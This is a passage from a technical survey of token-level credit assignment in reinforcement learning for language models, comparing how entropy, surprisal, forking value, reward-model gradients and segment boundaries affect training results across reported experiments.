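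Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last one to keep the total the same. The policy still achieved a higher reward than with a single final score, even when the noise was as large as the normal variation between tokens. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the timing of the rewards. Prefix differences raised LLaMA-7B's average score by 2.02 under PPO, but by only 0.33 under a method that has no critic and compares responses with one another.

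### Using the reward model's gradients

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, start from GRPO and change how strongly each token learns. A reward model's gradient predicts how its score would change if a different token stood at a given position. Hu and colleagues use it to estimate $C_t(v)$, the gain from token $v$ compared with the policy's average choice there. They then ask how much the predicted score would rise if the policy made its chosen token more likely:

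$$d_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[\pi(y_t)\,C_t(y_t) - \sum_v \pi(v)^2\,C_t(v)\right]$$

Here $\pi(v)$ is the probability of $v$ at that position, and $\sigma$ is the scale that GRPO uses to normalise rewards. Suppose there are two possible tokens whose predicted scores differ by 1 after normalisation, and the policy chose the better one. If each has a probability of 0.5, $d_t$ is 0.25. If the better token already has a probability of 0.99, $d_t$ is only 0.0002, because there is hardly anything left to gain.

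The response's advantage $\hat{A}$ then becomes

$$\tilde A_t = \hat{A}\, w_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\frac{\exp(\hat{A}\, d_t/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\hat{A}\, d_j/\tau)}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights can be. The weights are positive and average 1, so a correct response still encourages all its tokens and a poor one discourages all of them, but to different degrees. When a response corrected "Greek Empire" to "more accurately, Ancient Greece", the word "accurately" received a very high weight.

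The method beat GRPO on average with both Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), whether or not the model had prior instruction training. It increased computing time by 6% to 9%. The gains varied widely. On AlpacaEval, the Qwen model gained 12.2 points without prior instruction training but 0.9 with it, less than the standard deviation of 1.6 between runs. These win rates are not corrected for response length.

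Hu and colleagues compared several ways of assigning token credit on the first of these models. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Credit within the response | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| uniform (GRPO) | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| prefix differences | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| estimated effect of replacing the token | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| Hu and colleagues | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| the same weights in random order | 32.6 | 27.0 |

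Uniform credit beat prefix differences by a wide margin and roughly matched the replacement method. Shuffling the weights made the policy worse than uniform credit, so the gain depended on matching the weights to the right tokens. Li and colleagues found that training tolerated random errors in token rewards, but they used PPO, where early rewards help the critic. GRPO has no critic, which may be why inaccurate token credit did only harm here.

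Unlike shaping, this reweighting doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Suppose the reward model's gradient wrongly favours "Thus" over "So", although both lead to the same final scores. "Thus" is then reinforced more in good responses and penalised less in bad ones, so it becomes more common without improving the scores. With uniform credit, the updates would average to zero for both words. Hu and colleagues prove only that their weights increase the predicted reward of a small update under a linear approximation of the reward model, so the benefit depends on how accurate the reward model's gradients are.

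## Does a token's uncertainty predict its effect on the result?

When Hu and colleagues shuffled their method's token weights, it did worse than uniform credit, so unequal weights seem to help only if they fall on the right tokens. Many methods choose those tokens by entropy or surprisal, assuming that a choice matters more where the policy was less certain. Checking this assumption requires a separate measure of how much a choice matters. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) define one in *CreditFilter* and estimate it by sampling millions of continuations.

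### Forking value

The forking value of a position is the variance of the chance of success over the tokens the policy could choose there:

$$\nu_t = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\,\big(Q(s_t, v) - V(s_t)\big)^2$$

The difference in brackets is the advantage of token $v$, so the forking value is the average squared advantage at the position. It is 0 if every token the policy might choose leaves the same chance of success.

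For a pass/fail reward, Zhao and colleagues prove that the forking values along a response add up, on average, to the variance of the reward. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, then

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\nu_t] = \text{Var}(R) = p(1-p)$$

The proof starts with the sum of the advantages along a response, which is $R - p$. Whatever the earlier tokens were, the next token's advantage averages 0, so the product of two different tokens' advantages also averages 0. The average of $(R - p)^2$ is therefore the sum of the tokens' average squared advantages, which are the forking values.

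The policy in the earlier example chooses equally often between factoring, which succeeds in 90% of attempts, and substitution, which succeeds in 10%. The variance of its reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The choice of method has a forking value of 0.4² = 0.16, and the tokens after it account for the remaining 0.09.

The total is at most 0.25, so, like outcome information but unlike entropy, it doesn't grow with the length of the response. It is an average over all the responses to a prompt, so the total for a single response can be higher or lower.

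### Probability and consequence

Suppose we draw two tokens independently from the policy's distribution at one position. The forking value is the chance that they differ, multiplied by a measure of how much the difference matters:

$$\nu_t = C_t\,\kappa_t, \qquad C_t = 1 - \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)^2, \qquad \kappa_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s_t,v) - Q(s_t,v'))^2 \,\big|\, v \ne v'\big]$$

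Zhao and colleagues call $C_t$ the fork probability and $\kappa_t$ the fork consequence. The model's output gives the fork probability directly, but estimating the consequence requires generating new continuations from each token. Three example positions, each with two possible tokens, show how the factors combine.

| Choice | Probabilities | Chances of success | Entropy in bits | Fork probability | Consequence | Forking value |
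|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two synonyms | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| a digit | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.7, 0 | 0.29 | 0.095 | 0.245 | 0.023 |
| a method | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The choice between synonyms has as much entropy as the choice of method, and the digit has the least, although the digit affects the result and the synonyms don't. The digit affects the result even more than the method does, but the policy rarely gets the digit wrong.

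Entropy is still useful for ruling out positions. The consequence can't exceed 0.5, so the forking value is at most half the fork probability, and the fork probability never exceeds the entropy in nats. A position with almost no entropy therefore has almost no forking value. Like the entropy bound on outcome information, this bound rules out large average effects at near-certain positions but doesn't identify which uncertain positions matter.

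The digit also shows what surprisal can add. The policy's overall chance of success at that point is 0.665. The right digit raises it to 0.7, an advantage of 0.035, and the wrong one lowers it to 0, an advantage of −0.665. Their surprisals are 0.07 and 4.32 bits. When there are only two possible tokens, the advantage of the chosen one is always

$$A(v) = \big(1 - \pi_\theta(v)\big)\,\big(Q(v) - Q(v')\big)$$

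For a given gap between the chances of success, the more surprising token therefore has the larger effect. This is a good reason to consider surprisal as well as entropy, but neither measures the gap, so an unusual synonym has high surprisal even though it has no effect on the result.

Forking value also determines how much credit a position should get on average once the outcome is known. Zhao and colleagues show that the average advantage is $\nu_t/V(s_t)$ in correct responses and $-\nu_t/(1 - V(s_t))$ in wrong ones. For the choice of method, this gives 0.09/0.5 = 0.18 and −0.18. Of the correct responses, 80% use the better method, with an advantage of 0.3, and 20% use the worse one, with an advantage of −0.3, so the average is again 0.18. A training algorithm that keeps GRPO's single advantage and only rescales it should therefore give more weight to positions with higher forking values.

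### Measurements on a language model

Zhao and colleagues measured both factors on Qwen3-8B-Base before any reinforcement learning. They ranked the tokens of each response by entropy, from most to least uncertain, and sampled positions from every part of the ranking. At each position they tried up to eight possible next tokens, generated 48 continuations from each and checked the answers. Their most detailed experiment covered 400 correct and 400 wrong responses, with 3.58 million continuations in all.

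Sampling noise is a serious problem at this scale. If a token's true chance of success is 0.5, an estimate from 48 continuations has an error variance of about 0.005, which is larger than almost all the forking values they found. Their formula subtracts the expected noise, so its estimates are right on average, though some come out negative.

The fork probability fell steeply along the ranking. In correct responses it averaged 0.87 in the top 0.25% of tokens, 0.28 between 15% and 20%, and 0.004 between 60% and 80%. The consequence, which the table gives in thousandths, changed far less. The table also gives the typical gap in the chance of success between two different tokens, $\sqrt{2\kappa}$.

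| Entropy rank in the response | Correct: consequence | Correct: typical gap | Wrong: consequence | Wrong: typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.25% | 9.45 | 14 points | 1.95 | 6 points |
| 0.5% to 2.5% | 3.29 | 8 points | 0.73 | 4 points |
| 2.5% to 20% | 1.56 | 6 points | 0.31 | 2 points |
| beyond 20% | 3.79 | 9 points | 0.13 | 2 points |

The consequence was about six times as high in the top 0.25% of tokens by uncertainty, roughly two tokens per response, as between 2.5% and 20%. Beyond 20%, the estimates are too noisy to show a trend, and the 95% interval for correct responses runs from 1.56 to 7.33. Zhao and colleagues describe the consequence as approximately flat apart from the peak.

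Entropy therefore predicts a token's average effect, mostly because it identifies positions where the policy had a real alternative. The most uncertain fifth of tokens accounted for 62% of the forking value in correct responses and 82% in wrong ones. But when the policy is choosing between two different tokens, its uncertainty barely predicts how much the choice matters, except where uncertainty is highest.

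These are also averages over many positions, so they don't measure how well entropy ranks individual tokens. In an extreme example from Zhao and colleagues, a response consists of two coin tosses and only the second decides the reward. Both tosses have one bit of entropy, but the first has a forking value of 0 and the second has a forking value of 0.25. A band of real tokens with the same average entropy can contain both tokens that affect the reward and tokens that don't.

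The absolute values are less reliable than the comparison between ranks. In an earlier experiment with four next tokens per position and eight continuations from each, the estimated forking values summed to 2.4 times the theoretical total for correct responses and 3.0 times for wrong ones. The theorem applies to correct and wrong responses together, so one group could exceed the total if the other fell short, but both exceeded it.

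The detailed measurement of tokens' effects on the result also covers only one model. Zhao and colleagues repeated the smaller experiment on seven others, with 60 to 120 responses each. In all seven, fork probability fell as uncertainty fell, though much more slowly in Llama-3.1-8B than in the Qwen models. In six, the most uncertain tenth of tokens had a higher average forking value than the next 30%. The exception was the version of Qwen3-8B that had already been trained further, where the two groups were about equal. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the pattern measured in a base model may not hold throughout training.

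### Uncertain responses

Entropy also tends to be higher in responses that fail. *REWIND* (2026) collected multiple answers to each MATH500 problem and found that wrong answers had a higher average token entropy than correct answers to the same question in 88% of cases. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher average entropy than a randomly chosen correct one about 75% of the time. Comparing answers by the entropy of their single most uncertain token gave a lower figure, 68%.

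This describes whole responses and doesn't locate the tokens that caused the failure. If one decisive choice usually caused it, we might expect peak uncertainty to predict failure better than average uncertainty does. A policy that has gone wrong may also remain uncertain for hundreds of tokens afterwards. The measurements on Qwen3-8B-Base fit this explanation, since the choice of token at uncertain positions affected the chance of success much less in wrong responses than in correct ones. When a response already has almost no chance of success, further choices can't lower that chance much.

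### Training with the measured profile

CreditFilter uses the profile to weight tokens in training. It multiplies the advantage of a token at entropy rank $q$ by $2^{-q/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is 0.10 for correct responses and 0.14 for wrong ones. In a correct response, the multiplier is close to 1 for the most uncertain token, a half for a token a tenth of the way down the ranking, and a quarter for one a fifth of the way down, and it never falls below a tenth. The weights follow the fork probability, with the consequence assumed to be constant.

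The method also reduces the advantage of correct responses to prompts that the policy usually solves (damping), and moves back towards uniform credit when average entropy becomes very high.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base three times with CreditFilter and three times with DAPO, changing the order of the training problems each time. Average accuracy rose from 78.3% with DAPO to 86.0% with CreditFilter on MATH500, from 22.1% to 32.6% on AIME 2024, and from 16.7% to 25.8% on AIME 2025. One DAPO run was far worse than the others and accounts for much of this gap. In the other two pairs of runs, CreditFilter scored higher by an average of about 1 point on MATH500 and 6 points on each of the AIME tests.

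CreditFilter's responses were also much longer, so it trained on 2.1 times as many tokens. It still led when Zhao and colleagues compared the methods after equal numbers of training tokens. But DAPO scored higher on all three tests when they cut every answer off at 4,000 tokens, so longer reasoning is part of how CreditFilter improves accuracy.

The table compares single runs, all with the same damping, to test whether the improvement comes from matching the weights to forking value. The match is the squared cosine between the weights and the measured forking values, which is 1 when they are proportional. The last three columns give accuracy in per cent.

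| Weights within a response | Match, correct / wrong | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 0.21 / 0.16 | 71.3 | 16.8 | 13.8 |
| highest for the least uncertain tokens | 0.04 / 0.00 | 69.4 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| CreditFilter with $\lambda$ doubled | 0.57 / 0.48 | 72.2 | 21.8 | 19.0 |
| top 20% only | 0.40 / 0.51 | 85.4 | 38.0 | 28.0 |
| CreditFilter | 0.61 / 0.64 | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
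| CreditFilter with a random ranking | not measured | 84.9 | 25.5 | 21.7 |

Putting the most weight on the least uncertain tokens gave poor results, as the theory predicts. The rest of the table supports the theory less well. Doubling $\lambda$ matched the measured forking values about as closely as the top-20% rule did, but its accuracy was 9 to 16 points lower. The top-20% rule did about as well as CreditFilter despite a worse match. Over three pairs of runs, it was slightly ahead on both AIME tests and behind on MATH500.

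The random ranking gives each token a random weight at every step, so over many steps it weights all tokens in a response equally on average. Its updates are noisier than those from uniform weights with the same damping, but their average before clipping is almost the same. Yet its accuracy was 8 to 14 points higher. Either the extra noise helps training, or single runs vary by about that much. In both cases, the differences between other rows are weak evidence about forking value. CreditFilter beat the random ranking by 2.7 points on MATH500, 8.3 on AIME 2024 and 6.0 on AIME 2025, which is the fairer estimate of what the entropy order contributed.

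The base model's profile also became outdated during training. By the second half, the fork probability in wrong responses fell along the ranking only about half as fast as at the start. An adaptive version of CreditFilter re-estimated the widths at every step and scored 88.7%, 36.7% and 26.8% on the three tests.

Part of the disagreement over Wang and colleagues' top-20% rule comes from its ranking of tokens by uncertainty across a whole batch of responses. In Zhao and colleagues' DAPO setup, training with this batch-wide ranking scored 74.1% on MATH500 and 19.3% on AIME 2024, while ranking tokens within each response scored 82.5% and 32.2%. The batch-wide ranking favours long, uncertain responses, most of which are wrong, and can leave out almost all of a confident correct one. It also concentrates training on the responses where an uncertain choice tends to matter least.

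### Tests of surprisal weights

Training experiments provide less evidence about surprisal than about entropy. Zhao and colleagues also ran *STARE* (2026), which adjusts advantages according to the surprisal of the chosen tokens. In the run they compared directly with DAPO, STARE scored lower on MATH500 (82.4% against 83.0%), AIME 2024 (18.9% against 24.4%) and AIME 2025 (15.6% against 17.7%).

This run is only weak evidence against using surprisal, because STARE changes the weights only while average entropy is below a target, which happened only between steps 10 and 39 of 400. The rest of training was ordinary DAPO, so the gap of 5.5 points on AIME 2024 could be mostly variation between runs.

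Lv and colleagues' fixed limits on token probability are more relevant because they are also limits on surprisal, and they did worse than GRPO. A fixed limit treats the unlikely digit and an unlikely synonym the same way, and it doesn't depend on whether the policy had one alternative or a thousand.

### Planning words

Uncertain tokens might matter because many of them direct the reasoning. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this by identifying planning tokens without using entropy. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted every token in the remaining phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", as a planning token and all other tokens as execution tokens.

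More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the other high-entropy tokens varied only the wording or the details of a calculation. The high-entropy tokens that He and colleagues found included "therefore" and "thus", but the choice between them may have little effect on the result.

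The 10% figure partly reflects how rare planning phrases are. If planning tokens made up 2% of a response, they could make up at most 7% of the top 30% of tokens by entropy, even if all of them ranked that high. Wang, Xu and colleagues also classified tokens by the phrases they belong to and didn't measure how each one changed the chance of success, so the figure doesn't measure influence. Under their classification, a wrong digit counts as an execution token even if it makes the final answer wrong.

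The HICRA training method adds a fifth of the advantage's absolute value to every planning token, so an advantage of 0.5 in a correct response becomes 0.6, and −0.5 in a wrong one becomes −0.4. HICRA's average score over six mathematics benchmarks was 4.1 points higher than GRPO's on Qwen3-4B-Base but only 0.5 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored lower than GRPO on two of the six.

These gains are hard to attribute to better credit assignment. If a planning phrase has no effect on the result and appears equally often in correct and wrong responses, GRPO's updates to it average 0, whereas HICRA's average 0.1. HICRA therefore encourages planning phrases whether or not they helped. He and colleagues' method, HAPO, did the opposite in wrong responses by penalising uncertain tokens more strongly, and it also improved accuracy.

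When Wang, Xu and colleagues added a bonus for entropy at every token to GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 77.6% to 57.4%, while HICRA reached 80.2%. Evidently, a model can become more uncertain at every token without varying its approach to a problem more.

### Resampling a single response

A more direct way to find influential tokens is to take one response and generate new endings from each position. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. At each position they tried the likely alternatives to the chosen token, sampled several endings for each and recorded the final answers. They then used a statistical test to find sudden changes in the distribution of answers.

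In many responses, a single token changed the likely outcome. On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token, after which nearly all continuations gave the wrong answer, Mia Sara. It is easy to see why some of these tokens matter, such as the year in a response about the current British head of state. Others were punctuation marks, or a choice between "that" and "who".

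The unexpected forks are a problem for any method that decides which tokens matter by reading them, because two words that look interchangeable to a person may still lead the model to different answers. We assumed that the synonyms in the earlier example had zero forking value, and only resampling can show whether that holds for a real pair.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Forking Fast* that much of the apparent movement in such experiments is noise. An estimate from 20 endings can have a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for an estimate from 200. They used nearly two billion tokens to resample two 8-billion-parameter models' responses to 100 multiple-choice questions. With hundreds of endings per position, the distribution of answers was stable or drifted slowly along most of each response, and changed sharply at only a few points.

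This agrees with the low average forking values Zhao and colleagues found, although the two studies measure slightly different things. A sudden change in the answers shows the effect of the token the model chose. Forking value averages over all the tokens it could have chosen, so a position can have a high forking value even if the chosen token barely changed the odds. *Forking Fast* also tried only alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, which would miss most rare slips.

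Zhao and colleagues cite *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), which used resampling to find critical tokens in wrong solutions. Studying only failed responses is a good way to find harmful tokens, but it can't show how often equally uncertain tokens do no harm.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) resampled whole sentences instead. In two reasoning models, with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters, sentences that organise the reasoning influenced the answer more than sentences that carry out calculations. This supports the emphasis on planning, at least when influence is averaged over each kind of sentence. Most calculations are probably routine and correct, so their average influence can be low even if an occasional wrong one ruins the solution.

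### Attention entropy and random tokens

The uncertainty of the next token is only one way to describe its role. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, looked at how widely the model draws on the earlier text when it produces a token. They took the attention weights in one layer, which state how much each earlier position contributes, and calculated their entropy. If $a_{t,j}$ is the weight on position $j$ and there are $N_t$ positions, the normalized attention entropy is

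$$H^{\text{att}}_t = -\frac{1}{\log N_t}\sum_{j=1}^{N_t} a_{t,j} \log a_{t,j}$$

This measure is low when the model relies on a few positions and high when it draws on many. Over about 98,000 tokens, its correlation with next-token entropy was only −0.19. A model can be unsure of the next token while relying on two or three premises, or certain of it after combining evidence from the whole response.

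Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on different selections of tokens. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and how much it varied over repeated runs.

| Tokens in the update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| all | 34.4 ± 0.5 |
| random 20% | 33.7 ± 0.7 |
| high next-token entropy | 34.4 ± 1.1 |
| lowest 20% by attention entropy | 31.7 ± 0.4 |
| highest 20% by attention entropy | 22.1 ± 10.6 |
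| all, weighted by attention entropy | 37.4 ± 0.8 |

Selecting tokens with high next-token entropy made no difference to the average score compared with using all tokens, and the gain over using a random fifth of tokens was smaller than the variation between runs. On MATH, using high-entropy tokens gave 74.4%, against 71.8% for all tokens, but on AIME it gave only 1.8%, against 5.8% for all tokens and 8.1% for the random fifth.

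Random selection works because the update from a random fifth of the tokens points, on average, in the same direction as the update from all of them. Training on fewer tokens without losing accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected tokens mattered more than the rest. Redundancy among tokens may explain why the top-20% rule hardly changed the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' 8B model, but it doesn't easily explain the gains on their larger models or the poor result from training on the low-entropy 80%.

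When training used only tokens with high attention entropy, five of eight runs collapsed, but the other three reached 12.3% on AIME, more than twice the score from training on all tokens. The weighted version kept every token, giving more weight at first to those with low attention entropy and then shifting towards those with high. Li and colleagues interpret this as building a stable base before learning from more volatile updates. Attention entropy seems useful for deciding how to train, but Li and colleagues didn't resample the tokens, so the results don't show whether attention entropy predicts a token's effect on the answer.

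### Surprisal with and without feedback

Surprisal becomes more informative when we compare it with and without knowledge of the result. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, analyse methods that show the model some feedback $z$, such as the correct answer or an error message, and ask how likely it now finds each token of its original response. The token's reward is

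$$r_t = \log_2 \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, z)}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This reward is the token's surprisal without the feedback minus its surprisal with it. If the feedback is only that the response passed, the reward is also the logarithm of the hindsight ratio. Factoring had a probability of 0.5 before the outcome was known and 0.9 among the successes, so its surprisal falls from 1 bit to 0.15 and its reward is 0.85 bits. A synonym that makes no difference has a surprisal of 1 bit in both cases, so its reward is 0.

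Shen and colleagues show that the rewards along a response add up to the pointwise mutual information between the response and the feedback, which measures how much more likely the response makes that feedback:

$$\sum_t r_t = \log_2 \frac{P(z \mid x, y)}{P(z \mid x)}$$

If the policy succeeds half the time, the tokens of a correct response share exactly 1 bit, whatever the response's total surprisal.

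The result assumes that the model updates its probabilities according to Bayes' rule, but its training doesn't guarantee this. In a programming example, the feedback raised the probability of almost every token. The word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much reward as the choice of algorithm, probably because the feedback made any typical programming answer more likely.

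Their correction, CREDIT, also calculates the token's probability with the same response and feedback but an unrelated problem $x'$, and subtracts a fraction of its logarithm:

$$R_t = r_t - \lambda \log_2 \pi(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}, z)$$

Tokens that fit only the current problem get a higher reward than tokens that are likely whatever the problem is. In the programming example, the full correction favoured words such as "swap" and "contiguous" and penalised "median", which belonged to the wrong algorithm. In training, Shen and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of only 0.1.

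On science questions, methods that used feedback in this way did much better than GRPO. CREDIT had the best overall results on two models, although it mostly matched the uncorrected method where that method already did well. The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment, because the feedback included the correct answer, while GRPO used only whether each response was right.

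One method in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, SC-GRPO, is closer to a clean test. It compares the model's predictions with and without a correct solution from the same group of responses, and uses the difference to weight the tokens. SC-GRPO scored 83.8% on MATH500 against GRPO's 83.3%, 26.9% against 26.3% on AIME 2024, and 16.8% against 18.4% on AIME 2025. This is close to a null result, but the version tested was weak, because it used a base model instead of one with further training, and adding the solution changed most of the model's predictions very little.

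Another way to use outcomes is to compare tokens across responses. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) converts the model's internal state at each token into a set of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. A token earns more credit if its features are closer to those of tokens in correct responses to the same question than to those in wrong ones. The method improved average accuracy on three models, by up to 6.6% in mathematics and 5.6% in programming. Like feedback-conditioned surprisal, its scores depend on the outcome and can distinguish two equally uncertain tokens. But a token can also earn credit for resembling those in correct responses when an earlier choice had already decided the result.

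## Do the boundaries between units matter, or only their length?

If entropy helps find the choices that affect a result, it might also help decide where one unit should end and the next begin. Yin and colleagues cut responses at high-entropy tokens, and their segments did better than single tokens, sentences or whole responses. But those segments were also of medium length, and other segments of that length might have worked just as well. Varying the entropy cutoff changed both the length and the position of the segments, so we can't tell from their experiments whether position mattered or only length.

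To test whether boundaries matter, an experiment would move them and change nothing else. Suppose an entropy rule divides a response into segments of 4, 12 and 8 tokens. A control could use the same lengths in a random order, such as 12, 8 and 4, which keeps the number of segments and their average length the same. Both versions would need the same number of scores from the same source. The total surprisal of the response is the same under any division, so if the entropy rule's boundaries still gave better results, their positions would be the reason. The closest published experiments each meet some of these conditions.

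### How a misplaced cut can do harm

A simple formula from Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, shows why positions could matter. If all the tokens in a segment share one reward, the total error has two parts:

$$\text{error} = \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \sum_{i \in S_j} (r_i - \bar{r}_j)^2}_{\text{mismatch}} + \underbrace{n v}_{\text{noise}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of segments, $S_j$ is the set of tokens in segment $j$, $r_i$ is the true reward of token $i$, $\bar{r}_j$ is the reward segment $j$ receives, and $v$ is the variance of the noise in each score. Longer segments hide differences between their tokens, while more segments add noise. Suppose six tokens have true rewards of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, each segment receives the average of its tokens' rewards, and $v$ is 0.1.

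| Division | Mismatch | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| six single tokens | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| cut after the third token | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| cut after the second token | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| whole response | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

Splitting a response into two segments can be the best choice or worse than scoring single tokens, depending on a one-token shift in the boundary. According to the formula, the best places to cut are where the reward changes, which may not be where the policy was uncertain. For example, if the policy was uncertain which of two interchangeable words to use, a cut there adds a noisy score without reducing the mismatch.

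Li and colleagues therefore split responses where a reward model's token scores change sharply. They use separate thresholds for switching up and down, so that small fluctuations don't create tiny segments. The policy learns only from segments whose reward has the same sign as the whole response's reward, so a correct quotation inside a bad answer isn't penalized. This raised the win rate by about 10% over ordinary training and scores on standard benchmarks by 1.3% on average. But ordinary training uses the whole response, so the two methods differ both in their boundaries and in how much of the text they train on. Training on equal-length segments, filtered by the same rule, would show how much the boundaries contributed.

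### Grouping tokens in RLHF

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of grouping tokens while keeping the reward the same. Its method is PPO, except that it averages the critic's estimates over each group of tokens, calculates one advantage for the group and gives it to every token inside. The reward model still scores only the finished response, so the number of reward calls doesn't depend on the grouping.

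One version used groups of a fixed length, and another drew lengths at random from 2, 3, 5 and 10 tokens. A third used a parser to group tokens into grammatical phrases of fewer than five tokens. The fourth used perplexity, which rises and falls with average surprisal. A group continued as long as each new token lowered its running average, and a token that raised the average started a new group. If four tokens have surprisals of 4, 1, 0.5 and 3 bits, the average falls from 4 to 2.5 to 1.83, then rises to 2.13, so the fourth token starts a new group.

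The table gives results for the 2-billion-parameter models. The fixed groups were five tokens long for text and ten for programs. Win rates are against ordinary PPO, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Groups | Summaries: reward | Summaries: wins | Dialogue: reward | Dialogue: wins | Programs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| single tokens (PPO) | 0.83 | – | 1.31 | – | 4.92% |
| fixed length | 1.40 | 78% | 1.55 | 58% | 5.45% |
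| grammatical | 1.37 | 78% | 1.64 | 62% | 5.56% |
| perplexity | 1.27 | 72% | – | – | 5.26% |

Every kind of group beat single tokens, and groups based on surprisal did worst among the groupings wherever Chai and colleagues tested them. But the differences between groupings are small, and each win rate comes from 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 6 points.

Random groups did about as well as fixed ones on the reward model's score for summaries, and GPT-4 rated the random groups best for relevance, coherence and consistency. The four random lengths average five tokens, so the two versions had groups of similar length on average, and the exact positions of the boundaries seem to have made little difference. But neither version uses information to place boundaries. The perplexity rule does, but the average length of its groups is unknown, and length also affected the results. For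 summaries, the reward model gave its highest scores when the whole response was one group, while GPT-4 preferred groups of five. For dialogue, groups of ten earned the highest reward. The perplexity rule may therefore have done worse because its groups were the wrong length.

The experiment is also easier to interpret because it tests only credit assignment. The paper's formula uses one probability ratio for each group, but its published code keeps a ratio for every token and shares only the advantage within each group.

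### Cuts at low-probability tokens

The best evidence that boundary positions matter comes from *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Its method estimates credit as VinePPO does, from nine continuations at each boundary. A program checks the answers, so the method uses no reward model.

A token is a cutpoint if the policy gave it a probability below 0.9 (a surprisal above 0.15 bits). In one response about selling trees, the policy multiplied the price of a maple by 600, the number of pines, instead of by 24. The 6 in 600 was a cutpoint. A new segment begins after every fifth cutpoint, so segments are long where the policy is confident and short where it is not.

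Suppose a response has 90 tokens and all 15 of its cutpoints fall in the last 30. Three segments of equal length would contain 0, 0 and 15 cutpoints. The chance of success would hardly change over the first two segments, so the continuations there would measure mostly noise, and the third would group all the uncertain choices together. The cutpoint rule instead puts five cutpoints in each segment. It evens out the number of uncertain choices per segment more than it places boundaries at the peaks of uncertainty.

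On GSM8K, with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, this rule gave higher accuracy than equal-length segments or line breaks. Guo and colleagues gave the equal-length version three segments per response, more than the cutpoint version used, so the cutpoint version had fewer estimates to learn from. Neither extra sampling nor a better scorer can explain the result. However, the segments weren't exactly matched in length, and the comparison covers one small model on one set of problems.

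Segment length mattered too. Placing a boundary after every second cutpoint worked slightly better than after every fifth, but placing one after every hundredth worked much worse. With a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the method used far fewer segments than VinePPO, which cuts at line breaks, but only matched its performance. Well-placed cuts may therefore help mainly by reducing the amount of sampling needed.

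### Steps for process reward models

Researchers have also used uncertainty to define the steps that a process reward model scores. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cuts responses at the 2% of tokens with the lowest probability, a proportion taken from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of how much human thinking is deliberate. Only 2.7% of the cuts fell at line breaks, so the steps look quite unlike lines of a solution. Mathematical expressions contained under 4% of the tokens but 21% of the cuts. In programs, 80% of the cuts fell in comments, mostly where the model was planning its next lines.

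Liu and colleagues compared their reward models with published versions of *Math-Shepherd* and another model, ER-PRM. Those models were trained on different data, and ER-PRM's labels came from 16 continuations per step instead of eight, so the overall scores don't isolate the effect of the boundaries. A smaller experiment comes closer by keeping each reward model the same and changing only where it scores a solution, either at its usual positions or at five random ones. The table shows each model's accuracy in choosing the best of 64 solutions.

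| Reward model | Usual positions | Accuracy there | Accuracy at random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep, Llama | low-probability tokens | 90.45 | 90.22 |
| AdaptiveStep, Mistral | low-probability tokens | 85.82 | 86.96 |
| *Math-Shepherd* | line breaks | 86.50 | 86.20 |
| ER-PRM | line breaks | 88.70 | 87.71 |

Using random positions instead of low-probability ones changed accuracy by about 1 point at most, and in one case the random positions did better. The number of positions wasn't held fixed, but random scoring should have done clearly worse if the low-probability positions held information that the others lacked. However, this only tests where to read scores from a finished reward model, not whether the cuts helped during its training. How well a model chooses among solutions is also a poor guide to how well it assigns credit in reinforcement learning.

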